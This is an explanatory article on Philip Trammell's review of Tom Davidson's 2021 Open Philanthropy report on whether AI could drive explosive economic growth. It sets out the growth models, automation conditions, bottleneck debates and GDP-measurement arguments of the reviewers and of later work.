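# Philip Trammell's review of Tom Davidson's report on AI and explosive economic growth

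## Davidson's claim, the growth theory behind it and how the reviews were gathered

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published a long report by its researcher Tom Davidson on whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does today. Open Philanthropy had asked outside experts for comments, and an appendix links to eight of the reviews, including one by the economist Philip Trammell.

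At the time, Trammell worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which did research in philosophy, economics and psychology from 2018 to 2025, according to its *History of GPI*. Epoch AI's staff page *Phil Trammell* now lists him as a senior researcher at the research group, which studies trends in AI, and a research scholar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Davidson has also moved, and Forethought's page *Tom Davidson* lists him as a senior research fellow there.

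### The question

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year. GWP is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. At 30% growth, GWP doubles in under three years, compared with the 20 to 30 years each doubling has taken since 1900.

Davidson's question came out of a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2100 at about 80%, and had defined it as AI that drives GWP growth of roughly 20–30% a year. Davidson wanted to know whether there were strong economic reasons to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, in which case Cotra's forecast would have to be wrong. Explosive growth only has to be plausible for the answer to be no, which is a fairly low standard.

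Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and if that continues, nothing unusual happens by 2100. But over 10,000 years, growth in gross world product (GWP) looks super-exponential, meaning the yearly rate kept rising. The rate took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. David Roodman, another colleague, fitted a curve to the long series that reaches infinite output by 2047. His model also implies that growth is already about 7% a year, which is false. Davidson built a version that starts from actual recent growth and predicts the explosion about 40 years later.

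Curve-fitting of this kind settles little without some idea of what drove the acceleration. Davidson's first argument supplies one.

### The ideas feedback loop

In the idea-based account of history, people have ideas that raise output, and more output feeds more people, who have more ideas. Davidson's blog post *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) gives an example in which every 100 new ideas let the population double. A small early population might need 3,000 years to find 100 ideas, a larger one 1,000 years, and an even larger one only 300.

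The evidence for this is suggestive but rather thin. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their order by technology in 1500 matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. The chance of five regions matching by luck is only 1 in 120, but Davidson concedes that Eurasia also seems to have started with better plants and animals for farming, which is another possible explanation. Most papers on very long-run growth instead stress a single structural change around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect a further acceleration. The ancient data are too poor to decide between these two accounts. Davidson thought it likely that the loop played an important part, alongside that structural change.

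### Why some loops speed up and others fade

A standard production function shows what decides the matter:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is labour. The exponent of one third is illustrative. Because the exponents on capital and labour add up to one, doubling both the factories and the workers doubles the goods produced. Technology multiplies the whole because ideas are non-rival, meaning that a second factory can use the same solar-panel design without taking it away from the first.

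An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital always qualifies, because people invest part of what they produce in new machines. Labour and technology qualify in some periods and some models. Returns to accumulable inputs measure how much output rises when all of them double.

If an economy has 300 units of capital, produces 100 units of output a year and invests 20 of them, its capital grows by 6.7% a year, ignoring wear and tear. The table shows the economy after a doubling.

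| Inputs that double | New output | Returns | New growth rate of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 126 | Decreasing | 4.2% |
| Capital and labour | 200 | Constant | 6.7% |
| Capital, labour and technology | 400 | Increasing | 13.3% |

With decreasing returns, investment grows more slowly than the stock of capital, and growth fades. Increasing returns produce super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

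Anton Korinek, an economist who reviewed a draft of the report, used the same distinction to sort growth models. He explains in *Comments on GWP Growth* that a model with decreasing returns, such as the textbook Solow model, cannot sustain growth by itself. The modeller has to add an outside driver, usually technology that improves at a fixed rate, which is why economists call such a model exogenous. An endogenous model explains the driver, for instance through spending on research. Constant returns then give steady exponential growth, and increasing returns make growth accelerate.

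Growth models that rely on constant returns are fragile. In a model that Frankel published in 1962, technology improves as a by-product of investment, so A rises in line with K^η. With labour fixed, output then varies with K^(1/3 + η), and steady growth requires η to be exactly two thirds, which is a knife-edge condition. At 0.65 growth fades, and at 0.70 it accelerates without limit. Davidson found knife-edge conditions in many endogenous models and took this as a reason to doubt that growth will stay exponential. Korinek found this less persuasive because any predictive theory, including Newtonian physics, restricts the world in this way. He held that the test is whether the restriction is plausible and fits the data.

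### What changed around 1880

In the late nineteenth century, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated but no longer led to a larger population, so labour stopped being accumulable.

Davidson concludes that capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns. That looks odd beside the formula above, in which doubling A and K while L stays fixed raises output about 2.5 times. The explanation is that technology becomes harder to double. In semi-endogenous growth models, the yearly addition to technology is

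δ × A^φ × R^λ

where R is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, φ (below 1) governs how past discoveries affect the next ones, and λ allows for diminishing returns to adding researchers. Take the simple case in which φ is 0 and λ is 1. If 1,000 researchers add 10 units a year to a technology level of 1,000, technology grows by 1%. At a level of 2,000 the same researchers deliver 0.5%, and it takes 2,000 of them to get back to 1%.

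As long as more output led to more people, the number of researchers could grow faster and faster and overcome this difficulty. Once more output no longer led to more people, technology could grow only in proportion to the growth of the research workforce, and income growth settled at a steady 2% a year. Davidson gave explanations of this type for modern growth about a 75% probability. In the later essay *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell counts the report among the works that mostly take this semi-endogenous approach. The approach implies that as population growth slows this century, research and incomes should grow more slowly too, so Davidson also found stagnation highly plausible.

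Davidson thought the timing of the demographic transition was probably not a coincidence, and that steeper diminishing returns to research alone probably don't explain why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. In several of the models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had stayed accumulable, even with research as hard as it has proved to be, and without accumulable population the acceleration would have ended even if research had been much easier. This evidence comes from the models themselves, however, and Korinek preferred to attribute the change in growth at the industrial revolution to a break in the underlying economic relationships.

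### Putting AI in the place of workers

Davidson uses a toy scenario throughout in which Google announces AI robots that can do any task a human labourer can, for less money. Total labour becomes human labour plus robot labour, and since people can invest output in building robots, labour can be accumulated again. This puts the economy back in the bottom row of the table, with robots in place of extra people.

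Davidson's second argument reaches a similar conclusion using models designed for the period since 1900. The blog post gives the example of handing out excellent laptops, a billion at a time. By the tenth billion, another batch adds very little because nobody is free to use it. If AI systems can also do the work that people do on laptops, that limit goes away and the returns to building more machines rise sharply. Many standard models then produce explosive growth. Davidson drew here on several papers, including a draft survey by Trammell and Korinek, who both also reviewed his report.

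These two arguments both depend on increasing returns to accumulable inputs and share some mathematics, so they are not independent. A reader who distrusts growth models in general has grounds to discount both.

The third argument is for that reader. Growth has risen enormously over history, and if nobody really understands why, nobody can rule out another rise. An economist in 1600 would hardly have foreseen the industrial revolution. Such ignorance can leave explosive growth possible, but it gives no reason to expect it on any particular date, or from AI rather than something else.

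### The probabilities of 2021

In June 2021 Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. This figure is the product of two lower bounds. He gave a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI, roughly at human level, will arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100, and a more than one-third chance that growth will become explosive if it does.

His central estimate was higher, at about 30% in the report and about 25% in the blog post. An appendix shows how he got there:

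- He gave about 45% to the arrival by 2080 of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any remote job as well as a top human. This is a weighted average of Cotra's forecast (which he marked down), a survey of AI researchers and an earlier report of his own.
- Given AI robots this century, he put 80% on a strong tendency towards explosive growth. He started from 80% confidence in idea-based theories, went up to 90% because various other models agree with them, and came back down to 80% because no existing model may hold once machines replace people entirely.
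- He then allowed a 25% chance that some unanticipated bottleneck prevents the explosion. A bottleneck is a task or good that improves slowly and holds back total output however fast the rest improves.

The last two steps give a probability of about 60% (0.8 × 0.75) for explosive growth if AI robots are developed. Multiplying this by the 45% chance that they are developed gives 27%. The 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one percentage point.

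The bottleneck figure is the least certain of these, and Davidson admits he did "very little research" on it. If he had estimated the 60% figure directly, without the breakdown, he would have said about 75%. He adds that on another day the overall figure might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He gave a probability of about 40% to growth at or below the bottom of its recent range.

Economists were far more sceptical. In the survey Davidson relied on, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average under 5% a year to 2100. But the survey included no question about explosive growth and gave participants no information about AI or the longer historical record.

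### How Open Philanthropy gathered the reviews

Davidson writes in his blog post that Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of drafts. Appendix H of the report links to the reviews whose authors gave permission. It notes that Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed the final version, but has no such note for Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell or Ben Garfinkel.

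The acknowledgements fit this division. Davidson thanks Korinek, Growiec, Trammell and Garfinkel there for reviewing drafts in depth, along with David Roodman and Carl Shulman, whose reviews are not on the list. So Trammell's review appears to be of an earlier draft, though the list doesn't show which draft or when he read it. Davidson also warns that the report changed significantly after some of the reviews.

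Two of the reviewers who saw the final version were broadly favourable. Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, called it balanced. Gaggl, in *Comments from reviewer*, reported spending about seven hours on the material and found the assessment "quite reasonable", but doubted how long explosive growth could last.

Korinek's review best shows how the drafts changed, because Davidson wrote replies into it. Korinek was asked about the 30% threshold, missing considerations, knife-edge conditions and whether Open Philanthropy should publish the report. The draft had argued that models of explosive growth should be trusted only if labour is endogenous, meaning that more output leads to more labour. Korinek suggested a more general condition, increasing returns to all the factors that can accumulate, and Davidson replied that he liked this framing and had edited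 the report to match. This condition is now the central idea of the published abstract. Criticisms in any of the four draft reviews, including Trammell's, may therefore address wording that Davidson replaced before publication.

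## Trammell's review of the draft and how the published report differs

The link to Trammell's review in Appendix H of Davidson's report does not open, and searches found no other copy, so his answers are unknown. He probably received the same questions as Korinek, whose review includes them. The appendix's links to the Korinek, Growiec and Trammell reviews all end in the same heading code, which suggests a shared template.

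Open Philanthropy asked whether growth above 30% a year by 2100 was the right thing to look for. Korinek thought this covered only part of the issue, because AI could transform the world without a large rise in GWP. When asked what was missing, he wanted more weight given to the possibility that several unrelated processes happened to produce what looks like one smooth growth curve. His example was the size of living things, which were single-celled for billions of years before larger organisms appeared, and eventually dinosaurs. Extrapolating from that history would predict animals tall enough to touch the moon by now.

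Davidson agreed and replied that the report now makes clear that all growth models may omit something important. This doubt also lowers his published probability of explosive growth.

### Whether steady growth needs a coincidence

Despite Korinek's objection, the published report keeps the draft's argument about knife-edge conditions, with qualifications. Davidson cites a 2007 proof by Growiec that a wide class of endogenous models needs a knife-edge condition, but adds that some mechanism might explain why the condition holds. He considers two attempts to rescue steady growth:

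- Semi-endogenous models rely on steady population growth instead, which the UN does not expect to last through this century.
- In a 2020 model by the economist Peretto, research has increasing returns, but new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, at just the rate that keeps growth steady. Davidson doubts this model because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity. It still slightly raised his expectation of steady growth.

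Davidson's view changed during the project. He began by favouring Roodman's model over standard forecasts, partly because steady growth looked like a knife-edge case. He came to trust semi-endogenous models more, unless AI or something similar makes population accumulable again. It is unclear whether any reviewer prompted this change.

In *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, written after the review, Trammell says that he and Davidson both find the semi-endogenous view compelling. But he worries that the effective altruism community has relied on it too heavily. He thinks this reliance is partly a fluke, because the view's main proponent, Chad Jones, has also long been interested in AI and existential risk.

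### Fitting a curve to 10,000 years

Open Philanthropy also asked how seriously to take models fitted to very long-run data, such as Roodman's. Leaving out randomness and a term that is negligible today, Davidson writes Roodman's equation as

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B

where s is a constant and B sets how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady, and if B is positive, growth accelerates. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46% (2^0.55 = 1.46). Growth of 3% would become 4.4% after one doubling and 6.4% after two.

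Davidson refitted the model to parts of the record. With only data up to 1600, B falls to 0.18, so the growth rate rises 13% per doubling. With only data since 1800, which the model fits poorly, B is 0.03, and the growth rate rises 2% per doubling. Neither version gives a median date for explosive growth before 2200. Much of the acceleration in the full series therefore seems to come from the change between those periods, which is consistent with Korinek's preferred explanation, a structural break around the industrial revolution. Davidson thinks the data look slightly more like a smooth increase, though he puts little weight on this.

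Korinek took seriously the possibility of super-exponential growth over periods that matter to people, though not forever. He suggested that access to energy might limit advanced AI in the short term.

### When to trust these models

Davidson adopted Korinek's broader condition for the report's general argument but kept the draft's narrower one for models that extrapolate the long-run acceleration. In the published glossary, he still says we should trust these models only if population is accumulable.

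Korinek agreed that no one can use the models to predict when transformative AI will arrive, since they apply only once something close to it exists. A forecast would need evidence that technology has steadily got better at replacing workers over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of that in the data. He suggested watching instead for signs that the economy is moving towards increasing returns to accumulable inputs.

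## When automation makes growth accelerate in the models of Trammell, Korinek and Davidson

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) surveyed models of AI's long-run effects on growth, wages and labour's share of income, and set out how AI could speed up growth. They released a later version, Trammell and Korinek (2023), through the National Bureau of Economic Research and revised it in September 2025.

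The revision distinguishes between using AI to automate the production of goods, which lets machines build more machines, or "self-replicate", and using it to automate research, which lets machines design better machines, or "self-improve". Davidson cites a 2021 draft of the survey several times and says it very carefully analyzes a model close to one of his own.

### Machines that build machines

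An economy that adds machines but no workers currently gets diminishing returns. Whether this continues depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, a shortage of workers limits output however many machines there are, but if it is above 1, machines alone can raise output without limit. Trammell and Korinek put today's value at 1 or less and ask what happens if AI raises it.

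In the simplest case, machines replace workers perfectly:

Y = A × K + B × L

A is the yearly output of one machine, and B is the yearly output of one worker. Output can take the form of new machines, so A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and people invest 40% of output, the stock of machines eventually grows by 20% a year (ignoring wear and tear), even if technology never improves. Workers' output stays the same, so labour's share of income, B × L / Y, falls towards zero. If A rises as well, growth becomes super-exponential.

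Wages can rise even as labour's share vanishes. This happens if the elasticity is above 1 but machines are still imperfect substitutes for workers, because the growing stock of machines makes each worker slightly more useful. With perfect substitutes, wages stagnate unless workers themselves become more productive.

Land and natural resources could slow all this down. Trammell and Korinek note that resources earn less than 5% of income, and they consider a model in which that share stays fixed. Growth in the long run is then

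growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − capital's share)

Full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth rises from 1.5% to a steady 20%, below Davidson's threshold of 30%. Davidson uses a similar model with a land share of 10% and gets growth of nine times the rate of technological progress. He also reports a more detailed version by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers double in productivity every two years and full automation raises growth from 4.3% to 45%.

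Robots do not have to become cheaper for this to happen. If it is possible, at some cost, to build a machine that does all human work, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share is likely at some point, though their argument can't be used to predict when.

### Machines that do research

Dividing the semi-endogenous research equation given earlier by A, the level of technology, gives technology's growth rate:

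δ × A^(φ − 1) × R^λ

If machines take over research while factories still need workers, research effort R grows with capital, which grows with output. With a fixed workforce, output grows in line with technology A, so R does too, and the growth rate varies with A^(λ + φ − 1). Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than 1 − φ.

Trammell and Korinek cite a 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ is about a third of 1 − φ. If that is right, automating only research would not sustain even exponential growth unless the population grew. With population growth of 1% a year, automation would raise technology's long-run growth rate from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Labour would probably keep a positive share of income, since making goods would still take workers.

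Progress could still surge at first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

The ratio of one third may also be too low for the fields that matter most to AI. The survey's figures are about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, and either would be enough for acceleration. But both figures leave out any gains these fields made from progress elsewhere. Research may also depend on what people learn by producing things. If so, even a huge number of virtual researchers would eventually run short of new information.

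### The condition for acceleration

Automating part of the work in both factories and laboratories has a stronger effect than automating either alone. Davidson models this with Cobb-Douglas functions, in which the elasticity is exactly 1 and each input has a fixed exponent. With labour and land held constant, and ∝ meaning "is proportional to", the model is:

Y ∝ A^η × K^α

yearly addition to technology ∝ A^φ × K^β

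Here α and β are capital's exponents in production and research, η is technology's exponent in production, and φ is the effect of existing ideas on finding new ones. Davidson's condition for accelerating growth follows in three steps:

1. Investment keeps capital roughly proportional to output, so K ∝ A^η × K^α. Solving for capital gives K ∝ A^(η/(1 − α)).
2. Dividing the yearly addition to technology by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ − 1) × K^β.
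3. Substituting for K makes the growth rate proportional to A^(ηβ/(1 − α) − (1 − φ)).

Growth accelerates if that last exponent is positive, which means

ηβ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Growth is steady if the two sides are exactly equal, which is another knife-edge condition. The derivation is a shortcut, because capital lags behind output once growth accelerates, but Davidson's report links to a full proof.

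An illustrative case with η = 1 and φ = −1 shows how much depends on capital's exponents.

| | α = β = 0.3 | α = β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ηβ | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| (1 − α)(1 − φ) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Growth rate of technology after technology doubles | About a third of what it was | 128 times what it was |
| Does growth accelerate? | No | Yes |

No real economy could follow the right-hand column for long. The tipping point in this example is an exponent of two thirds.

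Davidson's numbers are less favourable. He sets φ at −2, following Bloom and colleagues, and both of capital's exponents at 0.4, in line with its recent share of income. The condition then fails, with 0.4 against a required 1.8. It would hold only if capital's share exceeded 75% in both production and research, which he thinks is unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by the end of the century.

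### Raising the elasticity above 1

A fixed exponent crudely represents AI that can replace workers outright, so Davidson also lets the elasticity vary, separately for production and research. In this version α and β are the combined shares of capital and labour, so a value of 0.9 leaves 10% for land. The last column uses η = 1, φ = −2 and α = β = 0.9.

| Elasticity in production | Elasticity in research | Growth accelerates if | Result |
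|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 | No |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | α ≥ 1 or φ > 1 | No, though yes without land |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | ηβ > 1 − φ | No (0.9 against 3) |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | ηβ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ | Yes (9 against 3) |

With these values, and with the same φ in every row, replacing workers in research alone does not make growth accelerate. Replacing them in production alone does so only if no fixed resource limits production. Replacing them in both makes growth accelerate even when land is a fixed resource and ideas get much harder to find.

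Davidson gives limited weight to the tipping point in capital's share, because it disappears in this more general model. He gives more weight to an elasticity above 1, and most to a third possibility, in which AI automates individual tasks very quickly. An economy consists of many tasks, and machines may replace people easily in some and hardly at all in others.

### Where the survey and the report differ

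Most of the formal modeling is the same in the two works. The condition that Trammell and Korinek derive for full automation is Davidson's condition with η set to 1, and both works use the task-based model by Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Chad Jones.

Davidson also assigns probabilities, which Trammell and Korinek explicitly decline to do. Their models mostly show what happens in the long run, while Davidson's estimates also depend on when AI arrives and how much to trust the equations.

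The survey has become more definite. Trammell and Korinek subtitled the original a guide to "the vast range of possibilities", which ran from negative growth to infinite output in finite time, though they noted that the latter is physically impossible. The 2025 revision drops the long introduction to growth economics, groups the models by whether production, research or both are automated, and states that automating production would "robustly" and dramatically raise growth. It still includes models in which automating research achieves little, for instance because firms stop investing in inventions that a rival will soon make obsolete. It cites Davidson's 2021 report once, in a passage on AI's dangers.

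The revision also found no sign of the change in economic data up to 2025. Capital and labour were still hard to substitute for one another, and growth was not rising.

### Ben Jones and the tasks that machines can't do

Jones, a co-author of the task-based model, thought 30% growth very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet growth in the United States has, if anything, slowed, because people also want things that computers do little to improve, such as electricity, travel and treatment for broken bones.

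Jones doubted that automating every task would be enough to make growth accelerate. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Getting across town faster requires someone to invent a faster vehicle, and inventions need experiments. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait a long time for one to be built.

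Trammell also questioned the argument from history. Growth rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, but from a starting point of 0.03% the rise would have been a hundredfold, so the ratio proves little. History clearly shows only a rise of about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument but did not abandon it.

The most useful part of their exchange concerns a number. Jones wrote that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold rise, using an elasticity of 2/3 between tasks. In the standard formula, output is

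(average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

where x is the amount produced of each task, starting at 1. An elasticity of 2/3 makes ρ equal to −1/2. As x goes to infinity for half the tasks, x^(−1/2) goes to zero and those tasks drop out of the sum. The other half leave an average of 1/2, and (1/2)^(−2) is 4.

Jones didn't state his elasticity, but the same formula gives his 50% at about 0.37.

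| Elasticity between tasks | Output if half of tasks become infinitely productive | Output if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 3.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 100 times |

A fourfold rise is enough for about five years of growth at 30%. This calculation also assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise eightfold. So bottlenecks of this strength allow a period of explosive growth but soon end it, unless automation keeps spreading.

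Davidson expected that it would. Once people had all the cheap services they wanted, AI systems could be used for other things, such as designing robots for construction work or finding treatments that extend life. Jones also expected displaced doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist. Davidson thought this could delay growth but not stop it for good, because a single region that allowed full automation would soon outgrow the others. By the end they were closer on how long 30% growth might last. Jones found a decade of it more plausible than a sustained run, and Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

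### How many tasks are enough

Later models differ on how much bottlenecks matter. In a model by Chad Jones and Tonetti, AI gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but "remarkably" slowly, because the tasks left to people hold back output even after machines have taken over most tasks.

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), supports the opposite conclusion. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on investment in computing power, and output depends on that share. Part of the output pays for more computing power. Production has constant returns to scale, users of the model can add a fixed resource such as land, and productivity grows only through AI.

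In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) use a default elasticity between tasks of about 0.6, so bottlenecks are slightly stronger than in Davidson's calculation. Growth in their model could still pass 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks, and it passed 30% a year once AI had automated between 50% and 70% of them. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how far automation could go, and displaced workers found no other tasks. With these assumptions, growth was 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive only around full automation.

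These results are a poor guide to timing. The model's default version predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. The model is more useful as evidence that an elasticity well below 1 does not by itself rule out explosive growth before full automation.

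The speed of automation probably explains much of the disagreement. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues (2026) extend the condition for acceleration to an economy with several research sectors that help one another. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where output heads for infinity. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

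### Too many researchers at once

All the research equations above assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test each improvement before starting on the next.

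The 2025 survey had raised this possibility but could only speculate about its size. Trammell now treats the ability to divide up research and recombine the results as a technology in its own right, which he calls parallelization technology. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means to use it all at once. If AI research would otherwise feed on itself and explode, there are three possibilities:

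- Parallelization technology keeps up with research effort, and the explosion happens as the usual models predict.
- It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, and the explosion happens more slowly.
- It improves only fast enough to support exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth. We can't tell from past data, because a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, and seeing at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

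This weakens the case for explosive growth from research alone more than it weakens the case from production. In the survey, if machines can replace workers in producing goods, growth accelerates even when technology improves at a constant rate, as long as no fixed resource limits it.

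## Whether faster production would appear as faster GDP growth

The growth models above mostly treat output as one quantity. Real economies make many different goods, and statisticians combine their growth into a single rate. Depending on how people spend their money, an enormous rise in production can raise that rate only slightly.

### How statisticians average growth

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, in which a good counts in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose 1% of spending goes to goods that grow by 100% a year and 99% goes to goods that grow by 2%:

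0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.98%

If these shares stay the same for ten years, output of the fast-growing goods rises about 1,000-fold while measured growth stays at about 3%. Statisticians keep updating the shares, a practice called chain-weighting, so a good that becomes very cheap may soon carry even less weight in measured growth.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that this average is a reliable guide to prosperity only if everyone has the same tastes and people divide their budgets between goods in the same way however rich they are. Neither condition is true. For example, a starving person spends a much larger share of their budget on food than a billionaire does. Yet most models of long-run growth assume both conditions.

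### New goods after full automation

In February 2025 Trammell published a short example, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, in which full automation eventually lowers GDP growth. The population is fixed, people consume everything at once, and there are at most two goods. A person's wellbeing is

ln(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the goods. Another unit of good 2 is always worth 1, but another unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, which halves each time its quantity doubles.

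1. At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows by 2% a year, and so does GDP.
2. When x₁ reaches 1, a new technology fully automates production and also makes good 2 possible. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year. People would now rather have more of good 2, so all the extra capacity goes into making it, and GDP grows by 30% a year.
3. By year 14, people consume 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2. Productivity in good 2 then stops growing, while productivity in good 1 grows by 100% a year. The value of another unit of good 1 falls as fast as its quantity rises, so it stays at 1/67 of spending. GDP growth is 100% / 67, or about 1.5%.

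Growth is now slower than it was before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, growth would have been 100%, but everyone would have been worse off.

The outcome depends on how quickly good 2 improves after year 14. The top row below shows Trammell's case, and the other two use his equations with different rates of improvement.

| Productivity growth in good 2 | GDP growth just after year 14 | GDP growth in the long run |
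|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 2% |
| 150% | 149% | 150% |

So GDP growth can end up lower than before automation, the same, or much higher. Physical production and welfare rise in all three cases, so the argument is no reason to expect AI to have little effect. It also doesn't show that slow growth is likely. In the same post, Trammell writes that advanced enough AI would more likely than not push world growth above the roughly 10% that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer countries.

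One commenter objected that this was just the Baumol effect, in which slow-improving goods take up a growing share of spending. The commenter argued that the same thing would happen if good 2 had always been possible but too expensive to buy, so past growth should still be a good guide. Trammell agreed about the mechanism but pointed out that people usually invoke Baumol effects for tasks that machines can't do, whereas here machines do everything. He also thought the new goods would arrive alongside automation, because the technology that automates existing work would also make them possible. Still, he said he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the direct boost from automation.

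The argument qualifies Trammell's survey with Korinek but doesn't overturn it. *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation*, which summarizes this post and a companion note on wages, presents the argument as an exception to a result on which standard models agree. Trammell has changed his mind more about what GDP growth indicates. He used to argue that AI's effect on growth was closely tied to its other effects, such as geopolitical disruption and existential risk, but now thinks the link is much weaker. It is unknown whether he raised any of this in his 2021 review.

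### When every good eventually becomes free

The 2025 post refers readers to a more mathematical illustration called *Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP*. The 2026 essay includes a model of this kind, in which production of every good approaches infinity but GDP growth stays constant. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so people spend their money on new books.

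The model has an endless series of goods that become free one after another. A person can get only a limited amount of wellbeing from any single good. A good that will become free in i periods has productivity 1/i, and people buy −ln(i) units of it. They buy no good that is more than one period away from being free.

| Periods until the good is free | Units bought | Growth rate per period | Weight in spending | Growth × weight |
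|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

(The weights are heights on a curve whose total area is 1, so a single weight can exceed 1.)

As a good approaches the point where it is free, its growth explodes but its weight in GDP shrinks to offset this, so GDP grows by 400% per period forever. The length of a period is arbitrary. If it were 200 years, GDP would grow at a steady 2% a year.

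Trammell tentatively suggests something like this helps explain why growth has been so steady since the demographic transition. Before then, economies mostly grew by supporting more people at a similar standard of living, which is close to making more copies of one good. Since then, growth has come more from new kinds of goods. This matters for Davidson's first argument because even if robots could make production accelerate as it did before 1880, GDP growth might not accelerate with it if people kept moving their spending to new goods.

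### Vollrath on demand

Dietrich Vollrath, another of Davidson's reviewers, put the probability of explosive GWP growth at about zero, even if AI could replace humans in every task. He put the probability of explosive growth in *productivity* at about 20%. His estimates differed partly because people might use higher productivity to work 15 hours a week or retire at 35, rather than to produce more.

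His other reason was demand. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in making one product and 10% in making another, and people want some of both. The first gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, and average growth falls towards 10%. The faster the first product improves, the sooner this happens. Vollrath saw a few ways to avoid this slowdown. New products, for example, could keep growth high for a while by giving people something else to buy. Trammell's example shows that this works only if the new products also improve quickly.

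The published report accepts that this has happened before. Davidson notes that farming became far more productive over the last few hundred years and now has little effect on overall growth, because people who have plenty of food don't want much more. In emails with Vollrath, he gave several reasons why demand might still not rule out 30% growth:

- Average world income was about a sixth of the US average, so catching up would mean a sixfold rise.
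- Some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the US average.
- Countries competing for military power might spend more on weapons as they got better at making them.
- People might build huge numbers of robots to do medical research.

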